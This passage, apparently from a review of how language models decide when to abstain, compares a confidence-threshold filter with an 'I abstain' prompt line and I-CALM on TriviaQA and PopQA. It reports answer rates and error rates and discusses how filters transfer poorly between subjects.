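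The filter scored higher than the "I abstain" line because it answered more questions. Across the 12 original models, at a threshold of 50%, the filter released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. The "I abstain" line let through 7%, and 82% of those were right. Per 100 questions, the filter gave about 33 right answers and 13 wrong ones, compared with about 6 right and 1 wrong for the "I abstain" line. When the two methods answered equal numbers of questions, the filter was not clearly better at choosing which ones to answer.

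Other comparisons are mixed. At equal answer rates on PopQA, filtering GPT-5 mini's answers by stated confidence left 32% of them wrong, compared with 36% for I-CALM. I-CALM did better with Llama 3 8B, leaving 52% wrong compared with 57% for the filter. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained, described earlier, also beat a confidence filter. Training can therefore improve on a simple filter, and it may be easier to train a separate judge than to build the decision whether to answer into the model's replies.

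Filters can fail when the questions change. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* set the filter using TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a 75% threshold. The filter released 29% of the answers and scored lower than both answering nothing and the "I abstain" line. A filter set on PopQA was too cautious on TriviaQA, though it still clearly beat the line at a 50% threshold. The success rate for the same internal probability can differ between subjects, so a developer who moves a filter to a new subject needs a set of known answers from that subject.
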